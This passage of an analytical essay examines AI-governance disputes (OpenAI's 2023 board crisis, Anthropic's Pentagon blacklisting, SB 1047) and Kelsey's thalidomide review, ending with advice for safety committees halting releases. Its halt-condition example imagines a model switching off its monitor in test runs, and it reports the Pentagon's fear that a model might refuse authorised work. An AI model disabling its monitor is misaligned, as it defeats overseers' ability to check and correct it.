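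An investor is in a similar position. Threatening to withhold money risks little if the staff are about to leave anyway, but it could ruin a good investment if they would have stayed and worked for Shear. Each side's decision depends on what it expects the other to do. One article can make both the employee and the investors think the other side is more likely to act, even if part of it is wrong. The employee also learns what everyone else now believes from an article they have all read, whereas she learns only that one person is angry from a colleague's private message.

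The effect on a director can be large. The invented director from the earlier example would give up $80,000 to keep a decision in place. If taking the blame for the company's collapse would cost this director $500,000, a 5% chance of collapse has an expected cost of $25,000, and the director keeps the decision. If staff and investors start acting together and the chance rises to 40%, the expected cost is $200,000, and the director reverses it. This can happen even if nobody thinks worse of the director's original reasons.

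It is easy to exaggerate how much the press was needed for this. OpenAI's employees could see how many of their colleagues had posted heart emojis without reading the news, and Altman and Nadella were texting directly. Coverage probably mattered more to people further from the centre, such as smaller investors, customers and junior staff who did not know what Microsoft was planning. People also published much of the influential material openly, under their own names. Brockman's account and Nadella's job offer were both posts on X, so even a perfect system for preventing leaks would not have stopped them.

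### Was it a safety decision?

The board's announcement of the dismissal was about candour, and Shear denied that any specific disagreement about safety had caused it. The board never said it was trying to slow down a reckless company, though many people still describe the dismissal as a cautious board's attempt to do so.

The most thorough denial came from WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated the dismissal. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It concluded that the directors acted because of a loss of trust between the board and Altman, not because of concerns about safety, security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors, customers and partners. The firm also concluded that the board's announcement had accurately described its reasons.

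The sworn testimony makes this harder to accept as a full answer. McCauley agreed that six matters had counted against Altman, four of which involved safety reviews or safety expertise. She also testified that the board had growing doubts about its oversight just as the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes the company had. Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she said "no" when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth.

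Murati has said that her own concerns were about management, but at the time she gave a different impression of what worried the directors. On that Sunday she texted Altman that they did not want his "hand on agi". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the human-level or better AI that OpenAI was founded to build.)

WilmerHale's conclusion and this testimony can both be true. For example, an airline's directors might dismiss its chief executive for telling them that inspectors had checked three planes when they had checked only one. The directors may have no reason to think the other two planes are faulty, and they could honestly deny any disagreement about a particular plane's safety. They would still care about the lie largely because it was about inspections.

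The four directors may also have had different motives. Safety was a central concern in McCauley's testimony. Sutskever's memo reads more like a complaint about management, with long passages on executives he believed Altman had set against one another. Toner testified to "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause", according to Newsday (2026). Her concerns included Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight.

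The dismissal was probably an attempt to restore the board's control over a company whose work the directors thought could be dangerous. The directors did not stop a model or delay a launch, and Shear took the job on the understanding that OpenAI would keep selling its models. The episode is therefore better evidence of how a board can lose a fight for control than of how the public would react if a board stopped a dangerous product and could show why.

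### The case that the directors were wrong

Sutskever wrote the main document against Altman, and his own testimony is the best evidence against the way the board used it. He testified that the process was rushed. His memo claimed that Altman had lost his job as head of the start-up investor Y Combinator for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who said she had heard it from Brad Lightcap, but he never asked Lightcap. He also did not speak to Jason Kwon about the disputed legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo. When a lawyer asked why he had not talked to the people named in the memo, he said, "It didn't occur to me."

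Sutskever also did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to, though at the time he had thought he knew. He said he had not since learned any facts that changed his view.

(Sutskever has interests of his own. He still holds a stake in OpenAI, which has grown in value since he left, and he thinks the company is probably paying his legal fees. But he also stood by much that is damaging to Altman, so it would be wrong to dismiss his evidence as a favour to the company.)

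WilmerHale criticised the process on similar grounds, finding that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important partners, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. They believed that removing him would ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. Bret Taylor, the new chair, told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to KION.

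The directors could have commissioned an outside investigation first and put Altman on leave while it ran. That would have given them findings from someone other than Murati to show staff and Microsoft. They might also have discovered how little support they had. Altman would have had time to organise against them, and Sutskever testified that he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". But secrecy protected the directors only until Friday noon. By Saturday they were facing the resistance they had feared, and they had no findings from an investigation to show anyone.

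The dismissal also failed by the standards of a director who cared mainly about safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. The company later dissolved her team, which studied the risks of advanced AI. Her testimony doesn't show that the failed dismissal caused this, but the old directors could at least have objected if they had kept their seats.

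None of these criticisms shows that Altman was honest with the board. Musk's expert on nonprofit governance, the law professor David Schizer, testified that a board cannot accept a chief executive's false claim that a model needs no safety review, even if the model turns out to be safe. Schizer had earned at least $300,000 from the case and was assuming, at the request of Musk's lawyers, that the claim was false, but his point is still a good one. A bad process makes a board more likely to be wrong, but it doesn't prove that this board was wrong.

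WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Boards often dismiss chief executives they could lawfully have kept, so these findings also leave open whether dismissing him was wise.

### What came out later

The investigation's independence is also open to some doubt. According to OpenAI (2023), a committee of Taylor and Larry Summers oversaw it, and both had joined the board in the settlement that brought Altman back. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence, but he was too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. A bigger problem is that outsiders have only a summary. The New Yorker reported that WilmerHale never released a written report, though many employees and executives had expected it to. Altman recalled that the new directors had received detailed oral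 briefings, but someone involved disputed this.

In May 2024, Toner became the first of the directors who had dismissed Altman to give a detailed public account. She said Altman had not told the board that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that two executives had described his behaviour to the board as "psychological abuse" and supported their complaints with screenshots. Employees deciding whether to sign a letter in November 2023 did not have this account to compare with Altman's version. They had only the board's one sentence about candour and a short message saying that the board stood by its decision.

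The depositions, which became public from late 2025, showed that senior executives had made specific accusations against Altman, so the directors had not acted on a whim or out of panic about a secret breakthrough. But they also showed that much of the case had come from Murati and that little of it had been checked.

The 2026 trial added sworn testimony. Murati said she was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Toner said she had not been surprised to learn about ChatGPT from Twitter, because she was used to the board not being very informed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Altman said that after his dismissal he was watching years of his work "about to be destroyed" (Quartz, 2026).

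All this evidence has barely changed the outcome. By the time of the trial, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, about ten times its valuation in the 2023 share sale, and Altman was still in charge. Even if new documents change people's opinions of the dismissal, a board can't easily reopen a settlement that everyone has relied on for two years.

### What the verdict decided

On 18 May 2026, a nine-member jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, agreed and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk had asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman, dismantle the for-profit company, and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

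According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jurors did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose or whether Microsoft had helped them. They also did not rule on OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself behaved badly by trying to hire away its staff.

The verdict has even less to do with the events of November 2023. The time limits depended on whether the harm Musk alleged had happened before dates ranging from August 2021 to August 2022, according to The American Bazaar (2026). The board dismissed Altman more than a year after the latest of those dates. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* describes how Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility, but the jurors could have returned the same verdict whether or not they believed that testimony.

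Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Decoder (2026). If he wins on the time limit, a court may eventually have to decide whether OpenAI's leaders misused a charity, but it would not have to decide whether four directors were right to dismiss one of those leaders.

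## Pressure on regulators and companies that refuse or restrict

OpenAI's directors had no outside body to back them once the staff and Microsoft wanted Altman restored. Frances Kelsey, a medical reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, ranked far below a company director, but she could rely on a statute, and she used it to keep the sedative thalidomide off the American market.

### Frances Kelsey and the sixty-day clock

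Kelsey joined the FDA in August 1960 and received the thalidomide application a month later. In an oral history for the agency, she recalls that her supervisors gave it to her as the newest reviewer because they expected no problems with a sleeping pill. The drug company Merrell had applied to sell the drug in America, and a German firm had sold it widely in Europe since about 1957.

The law gave the agency sixty days to object, and if nobody did, the company could start selling the drug, even if a reviewer had just forgotten. But a reviewer could declare an application incomplete and list what was missing, which the company then had to supply before resubmitting. A chemist, a pharmacologist and a medical officer each read the file, and any of them could hold it up. The company had to show that the drug was safe, so Kelsey did not have to show that it was dangerous.

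Frances Kelsey's first complaint about the thalidomide application was that many of the doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to studies. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients on thalidomide who had developed painful nerve damage in their arms and feet. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, had seen the letter but had not mentioned it in several phone calls. In May she wrote to him that the company seemed to have known of the problem without disclosing it forthrightly, and he called her letter slightly libellous. She reasoned that a drug that harmed adults after a few months might also harm a fetus, so she asked about its use in pregnancy. Merrell had studied its use only near the end of pregnancy. She was not thinking of missing limbs, and the reports of them from Germany surprised her.

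Merrell pressured Kelsey in private to approve thalidomide. It complained to her and to her superiors, according to the Los Angeles Times (2015), and Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* describes relentless calls and memos. Company staff told her they wanted the drug on sale before Christmas, the best season for sedatives. In September 1961 Merrell brought its own clinical investigators to a meeting, which Kelsey remembered as an ordeal because the company had picked people who would support it. The criticism stopped when somebody asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy and nobody had the data. Merrell had one decent argument, which was that people could kill themselves with the barbiturates then on sale but not easily with thalidomide. Kelsey thought there was a little truth in it.

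Private pressure is hard to resist because nobody outside knows that there is anyone to support. Kelsey warned officials at her own agency in a memo that "another alternative to quitting might be to yield to the pressure". She took their answer to mean that pressure came with the job. If she had yielded, the public would probably have learned of it only after the drug had harmed people.

On 30 November 1961, Murray told the agency that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide. Merrell formally withdrew its application in March 1962. Most Americans did not hear about any of this until that summer. Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* describes the delay as puzzling, because German and British doctors had suspected the drug since the previous November. In July, Morton Mintz of *The Washington Post* published an article that made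 Kelsey famous. By most accounts he got the story from the staff of Senator Estes Kefauver, who had spent years trying to pass a stricter drug law.

The article helped Kefauver, but it came too late to help Kelsey hold out, because Merrell had given up four months earlier. Hektoen International (2017) credits the coverage with enabling Kefauver to pass his law, and Kelsey recalled that opposition to it "suddenly melted away". Kefauver's group also put her name forward for the presidential medal she received in August. In Hess's terms this was a policy leak, and it produced a true story that the public badly needed.

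The coverage also exposed a gap in the old law, which gave Kelsey authority over sales but not over trials. Merrell had sent thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called trials, and had told some of them not to worry much about keeping records. Kelsey did not learn about most of these doctors until after the application was withdrawn. The agency eventually found about seventeen affected children in the United States. In roughly half the cases, the mother had got the drug overseas.

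People remember Kelsey because thalidomide turned out to be so harmful. A reviewer who delayed a useful drug for fourteen months on equally reasonable grounds would have used the same power, but nobody would have celebrated her.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon's deadline

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a contract that let the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) use Claude for national security work, except for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), whose chronology comes from a court opinion.

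In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), defended the two exceptions on different grounds. He wrote that today's AI is too unreliable to select and attack targets with no human involved, though such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. On surveillance, he objected that the law lets the government buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, which AI could assemble into a picture of anyone's life.

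The Pentagon thought the exceptions had too many grey areas to be workable, and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. Hegseth told Amodei that no company would dictate how the military made operational decisions. This is a serious argument because voters who dislike a government's military policy can remove that government, but not Anthropic's board.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How the public learned of it |
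| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 February | A threat that Anthropic will "pay a price" | An unnamed senior Pentagon official |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Amodei until Friday evening to agree | Unnamed officials and another unnamed source |
| 26 February | Amodei refuses | A signed statement |
| 27 February | Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth calls Anthropic a supply chain risk | Posts under their own names |
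| 4 March | An angry internal post by Amodei reaches the press | A leak from an unknown source |
| 4 March | The Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, writes that the two sides are "very close" | An email that Anthropic later filed in court |
| 5 March | Michael denies that any negotiation is active | A post under his own name |

Hegseth had threatened either to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to supply what national defence requires, or to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied that Claude was essential and the second that it was a danger. Cancelling the contract would have been a weak threat, because it was worth up to $200 million, or about 1.4% of the $14 billion Anthropic was then earning in a year. The designation was far more serious because companies that work with the Pentagon might have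 to certify that they did not use Claude in that work, and Anthropic had recently said that eight of the ten largest American companies were its customers.

### Who used the press, and how

The first reports relied heavily on officials who would not give their names. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) attributed the "pay a price" threat to an unnamed official and quoted a milder statement from the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, that the relationship was under review. A source told Axios that senior defence officials had welcomed the chance to pick a public fight. It is not known whether anyone authorised the threat.

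Nine days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), on the Pentagon's first steps towards a blacklist, reprinted the same sentence and described it as a remark from earlier that week, so readers could easily have thought there were two threats instead of one.

Unnamed sources also disagreed about the mood of the 24 February meeting. In Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), a senior defence official calls it "not warm and fuzzy at all", while another source calls it cordial and says Hegseth praised Claude. But the accounts agree on the threats, which the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) confirmed with a Pentagon official and a person familiar with the meeting, neither of whom had permission to speak publicly.

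Anthropic argued its case mostly in public. Amodei published his refusal and his reasons a day before the deadline. A board defending a confidential safety halt can rarely do the same. But unnamed people close to the company also talked to the press. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that by late March some of them were saying a deal had been very close and were pressing both sides to reopen talks.

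The leak of 4 March hurt Anthropic. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the tone of the leaked post, which he had written within hours of the announcements on 27 February. He said the company had neither leaked it nor told anyone else to. That is believable, because the post came out just as Michael was emailing that an agreement was close. Hegseth had signed the formal designation on 3 March, before both the leak and the email, so the talks may have had little chance anyway, and the leak may not be to blame for Michael's public denial on 5 March.

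### Two courts and two answers

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and each led to a different court, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. Judge Rita Lin heard one case in San Francisco. The other went straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. The Pentagon's records gave Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the designation. Lin called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to Techdirt's *Hegseth’s War On Anthropic Encounters The First Amendment* (2026). By the summer, the government had backed away from its main technical argument, that Anthropic might have secret access to Claude inside military systems. In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that officials wanted to make a public example of the company and had no articulable basis for thinking it would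 sabotage its model, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

Her ruling struck down the government-wide ban and the order barring military contractors from doing business with Anthropic, but it did not force anyone to buy Claude. The Pentagon may still decide that Anthropic's terms make Claude the wrong product, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

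On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority rejected the retaliation claim and accepted Hegseth's fear that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

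The two rulings differ mainly on how much evidence a court should demand when the government cites national security. Lin asked what reason there was to expect sabotage from this company in particular, while the D.C. Circuit's majority asked whether the fear was reasonable, a much easier test for the government to pass.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* bases this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings for the executive.

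Anthropic never gave up its restrictions, and it says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. But by early October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, so the restrictions no longer limited anything the military did. OpenAI had made its own deal within hours of the blacklisting. Whether Anthropic's refusal prevented any surveillance or autonomous attack depends on what the Pentagon's other suppliers allow, which Anthropic's contract can't control.

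Because Anthropic made its criticism openly, officials could punish the company for it. That openness also protected Anthropic, because it let Lin connect the punishment to the criticism. An anonymous source whose employer correctly guesses who they are and punishes them would find that connection much harder to prove.

### SB 1047 and claims that anyone could check

Opponents of California's Senate Bill 1047 had an easier task because the restriction did not exist yet. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. The final version covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, as well as expensive modifications of those models. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack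 causing at least $500 million in damage. The state attorney general could have sued developers who did not comply.

Investors, companies and academics attacked the bill in signed letters and articles. This was open advocacy about a public text, though some of the claims were wrong.

- **Prison.** A letter organised by the start-up investor Y Combinator warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. The draft at that time made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, but perjury means knowingly lying, so a merely careless developer would not have committed it. Wiener removed the criminal penalty in August anyway.
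- **Open models.** The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote that a compulsory "kill switch" would make people afraid to build on models they had downloaded. The final bill required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. Li's wider worry had more to it, since a developer could have been liable for harm done with a cheaply modified copy, and anyone who downloads a model can strip out its safeguards.
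- **Flight from California.** OpenAI argued that the bill would drive talent out of the state and that Congress should regulate instead. The text can't confirm or refute a forecast like this.

Supporters made debatable claims too. Wiener called the bill light-touch and said that under it, large companies would do the safety testing they had already promised. But nobody could sue the companies for breaking those promises, so turning them into law was a bigger change than he implied. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter saying that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks. The signers knew the technology well, but their claim was also a forecast.

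Both sides also commissioned polls. One for the Center for AI Safety, a sponsor of the bill, found that 77% of Californians supported requiring companies to test AI models for safety risks. The California Chamber of Commerce told respondents that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and found 28% in favour. Neither question described the bill fairly. The wording influenced answers much as the choice of documents in a selective leak influences readers, except that anyone could read the questions.

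Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even basic functions. None of these objections relies on the claim about prison, and the first is that the bill covered too little. Earlier that month, however, he had publicly expressed concern about a chilling effect on open-source developers, so he had probably heard the campaign's arguments, though it is hard to say how much they influenced him. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that focuses more on disclosure.

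### Spending against Alex Bores

After California, AI industry opponents of state regulation began to spend on elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC whose major backers included Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates, and it must disclose its donors.

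The fund's first target was Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In November 2025 the fund's leaders promised a multimillion-dollar effort to defeat him. An affiliated group ran advertisements that contained little about AI and attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplied the immigration authorities, even though one of Palantir's founders, Joe Lonsdale, was among Leading the Future's backers.

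Bores publicised the attacks and used them to raise money. There was AI money on his side too. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, and an allied committee ran ads supporting Bores.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a weakened RAISE Act in December 2025, six months before the Democratic primary, so defeating Bores could not repeal it. The spending against him makes more sense as a warning to other legislators. If a lawmaker in another state drops a similar bill after seeing an opponent's advertisements, that decision will not appear in any voting record.

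### A statute, a contract and votes

Each of these people and organisations could be overruled, but by different opponents and at different prices.

| Decision-maker | What it had | Who could lawfully undo the decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kelsey | A statute that made the company prove safety | Her superiors, or Congress by changing the law |
| Anthropic | Terms in a contract | Nobody could force a new contract without special powers, but the customer could leave |
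| California's legislature | Majorities in both houses | The governor, unless two-thirds of each house overrode him |
| Bores | A seat in a legislature, and a law already passed | Voters could reject him, but only lawmakers or a court could remove the law |

Delay helped Kelsey because Merrell could not sell the drug unless it persuaded particular officials. With SB 1047, delay instead helped the opponents, who needed to stop the bill only once, while its supporters needed both houses and the governor to agree. California's legislature has not overridden a veto in more than four decades.

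The statute Kelsey worked under protected the agency's decision better than it protected her. Her superiors could have legally given the file to a more compliant reviewer without any publicity. They left it with her. If they had reassigned it, legal authority would have helped her much less.

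## How an overseer can prepare for a press campaign

A safety committee at an AI company has no statute like the one Frances Kelsey relied on, but it can arrange similar advantages before a dispute starts. The evidence that this helps is thin. It comes from individual cases, experiments on consumers and mock jurors, and reasoning about incentives, because nobody has run a randomized trial of boards preparing for a press campaign.

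### Triggers and a checked record

A trigger is a result that a company agrees in advance will stop a release, such as a model passing a certain hacking test. Having a trigger makes it harder to claim that the directors panicked or acted on a grudge, because the rule was set before the dispute and the people objecting may have approved it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains such triggers. When the company's Astra model approached the framework's critical level of hacking ability in 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training and testing, according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

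The same group describes how triggers fail. OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model reached a critical level, but it classed Astra as critical without having set out the safeguards such a model would need. If a trigger has no agreed response, the company has to negotiate one while the launch team waits. Opponents can also use triggers against an overseer by telling a reporter that a halted model stayed within every threshold. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General addresses this by letting the safety committee halt a release even when the thresholds would permit it.

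A written record helps against a selective leak because the committee can respond with the documents that were left out. The record should name a witness for each important claim, and someone with no stake in the decision should check the claim. In 2023, OpenAI's directors relied on a memo whose author had not checked key claims with the people it named. The record should also include the product team's reply and any test results that weigh against the decision.

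Such a record can leak too, and lawyers can demand it in a lawsuit. Checking the evidence also takes days, so a committee that sees an immediate danger may have to halt the work first and admit that it is still checking.

### Giving the reasons first

Stealing thunder means disclosing bad news about yourself before someone else does. Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) tested it on a company in crisis. Participants who first learned of the crisis from the company, rather than from another party, rated the company as more credible and tended to see the crisis as less severe.

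Later results are less encouraging. Lee (2016), in *Weathering the crisis*, found that early disclosure worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the company was trying to persuade them, but found no effect on how severe people thought the crisis was. Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003) found that the benefit disappeared among mock jurors once the opposing lawyer pointed out the tactic. Someone fighting a halt could do the same by telling reporters that the committee is only trying to get ahead of the story.

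Most of these experiments are also too small to show when the tactic works. In *Should the shady steal thunder?*, Beldad, Laar and Hegner (2018) tested whether its success depends on a company's earlier reputation and the type of harm. They divided 273 Dutch participants among eight versions of a crisis, or about 34 per version. With two groups of that size, a difference must be about 0.7 standard deviations for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is large for an experiment on persuasion, so they could easily miss a real but modest benefit for a distrusted company.

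Participants in such studies typically read about a company that admits a fault. A committee that halts a model is defending its own decision, which is less surprising than admitting a fault and so less likely to make the committee look honest. The closest equivalent would be for the committee to disclose the halt's weak points, such as a 3–2 vote, a likely cost of $200 million, or a new test that might be wrong. A source would then have little left to offer a reporter as an exclusive.

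Lee found a stronger effect among people attached to the brand. If that carries over, early disclosure should work better on a company's staff than on newspaper readers. Disclosure will probably backfire if a later leak shows that the committee left out something important.

### What lawyers can clear in advance

According to *How to tell the crisis*, crisis managers urge quick and full disclosure, but organisations often hesitate or stay silent because they fear the legal consequences of what a spokesperson might say. A committee that first asks its lawyers on the day a reporter calls will probably have to decline to comment. If the lawyers clear a statement beforehand, with blanks for the latest test results, the committee can answer within the hour.

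American defamation law covers false statements of fact that damage someone's reputation. "The model switched off its monitor in 3 of 40 runs" accuses nobody, whereas "the head of product hid the results" needs proof. Legal privilege keeps a client's conversations with its lawyers confidential, but a committee that publishes the advice it received may lose that protection for related advice too. Publishing the facts without the lawyers' opinion of them is safer. Employment law matters mostly when the dispute involves a dismissal, since an executive's contract may forbid either side to disparage the other.

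Securities law forbids a company to mislead people who buy its shares, even in a private sale. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that pure silence does not break the main rule against misleading statements but that half-truths can. Blaming a safety halt on "scheduling" is therefore riskier than declining to comment. A listed company must also explain some departures. The SEC found in 2007 that Hewlett-Packard should have reported why Tom Perkins resigned.

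Legal clearance can fail because the company's lawyers take most of their instructions from executives, who may oppose the halt, so a committee needs its own lawyer. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to disclose whether its nonprofit board has its own lawyer.

### Who hears first, and who speaks

Briefing staff and investors early matters most when they would otherwise learn of a halt from the press and start guessing what everyone else will do. But each extra person who knows could leak it. If each has a 2% chance of telling a reporter before the announcement, the chance of a leak is 18% with ten people (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and 64% with fifty.

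A sensible compromise is to brief regulators and the most important partner an hour or two ahead, then all staff together, then the press. That is more notice than Microsoft got in November 2023, but it also gives a hostile partner time to start organising, so the committee should make its decision final before it briefs anyone.

Staff will also want to know what the halt costs them. A company could promise in advance that a safety halt won't cancel launch bonuses or postpone a planned share sale. That would remove one reason to revolt, although no company can promise what its shares will be worth.

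The argument for a single spokesperson rests mainly on cases with several spokespeople, as when Brad Lightcap's memo undercut OpenAI's directors in 2023. One person who knows the record can prevent such contradictions. The spokesperson should sit on the committee, because an executive may change sides, as Mira Murati did, and should have a deputy. The committee must also make clear that the rule covers only who speaks on its behalf. If staff think it bans them from reporting dangers, the people most likely to know when the committee is wrong will stay silent.

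### Conditions for ending a halt

A narrow halt stops one model or feature, and the committee states at the start what would end the halt. This makes it harder for opponents to say that the directors are against the whole product. Engineers also still have work to do, so they have less reason to look for other jobs.

OpenAI's committee seems to have delayed releases quietly. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that it had formally requested two delays and had caused others by asking for more data. He said that nobody had pushed back. This is encouraging, but the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted, and it may have met little resistance because the delays were short and the releases unimportant.

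Outsiders should be able to check whether the condition for lifting a halt has been met. Suppose a model switched off its monitor in 3 of 40 test runs. The committee could agree to lift the halt after 300 new runs without a failure. If the true failure rate were still 1%, the chance of passing would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. But if the company submits five patched versions, each with a 1% failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or roughly 23%. The committee should therefore count every attempt and require a longer test after each failure. It also has to reserve the right to continue the halt if a different danger turns up, though opponents will accuse it of changing the terms if it uses that right.

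The terms agreed to end a halt can stay in force after it is over. In 2026, the US government suspended some Anthropic models for nineteen days and lifted the suspension after negotiating over safeguards. *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* calls the agreed cybersecurity filters "de facto regulation" because Anthropic can no longer loosen them on its own. Anyone negotiating the end of a halt should decide which conditions are permanent.

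### Anthropic's trust

None of this preparation helps much if an opponent can replace the committee. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to prevent that. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees choose a majority of the company's directors and are meant to be insulated from any financial interest in Anthropic. The trust started with one of five board seats, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains, and now has four of seven. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can also stop company decisions.

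Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its seven founders control 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, according to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026). An activist investor therefore can't win a proxy fight while the founders stay together. If the founders can't form a majority among themselves, their share votes in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders, according to *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. A campaign that split the founders could give outside investors the deciding votes.

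Suppliers have other kinds of leverage. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers financing to help pay for it, and has bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares. Google bought about $10 billion, and Anthropic can still request another $10 billion of financing from it, subject to conditions. A supplier that disliked a halt could delay loans or deliveries without casting a vote.

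The trust is weaker against the company's own staff. One of its four directors holds a "designated" seat. If the trust fills that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the change and send it to a vote of employees, 凤凰网 reports. The board has seven seats, so this one can decide whether the trust's directors have a majority. Employees might well vote for a candidate who would end a halt that threatened the value of everyone's shares, but they could also use the vote to protect a cautious director.

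A more immediate weakness was that one of the trust's board seats was vacant in October, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. The chief executive could break a tie under the charter then in force, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), so Dario Amodei could have settled a 3–3 vote on a halt.

It is also unclear who can change the trust. An earlier version of its terms let a large enough majority of stockholders amend it without the trustees' consent, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. loops found no such provision in the company's charter but noted that the trust agreement is not public.

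### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's safety committee has more direct power than Anthropic's trustees because it can halt a particular release. The committee is part of the nonprofit, and a contract gives it the right to approve the for-profit company's safety and security decisions. Its chair may attend all of the company's board and committee meetings. Only the nonprofit can appoint the company's directors, so outside investors cannot elect replacements.

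The committee is more exposed to the nonprofit's board, which could narrow the committee's authority. The board would have to notify the California Attorney General before making any material change, and Delaware News reports that Delaware's attorney general gets advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. Notice gives a regulator time to object, but the California agreement does not require the attorney general's consent.

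The boards also overlap. In September 2026, Kolter was the only nonprofit director without a seat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain reports that two directors appointed to both boards in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The committee's members are part-time, and the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the company. An overseer without staff depends on the company for the evidence needed to defend a halt.

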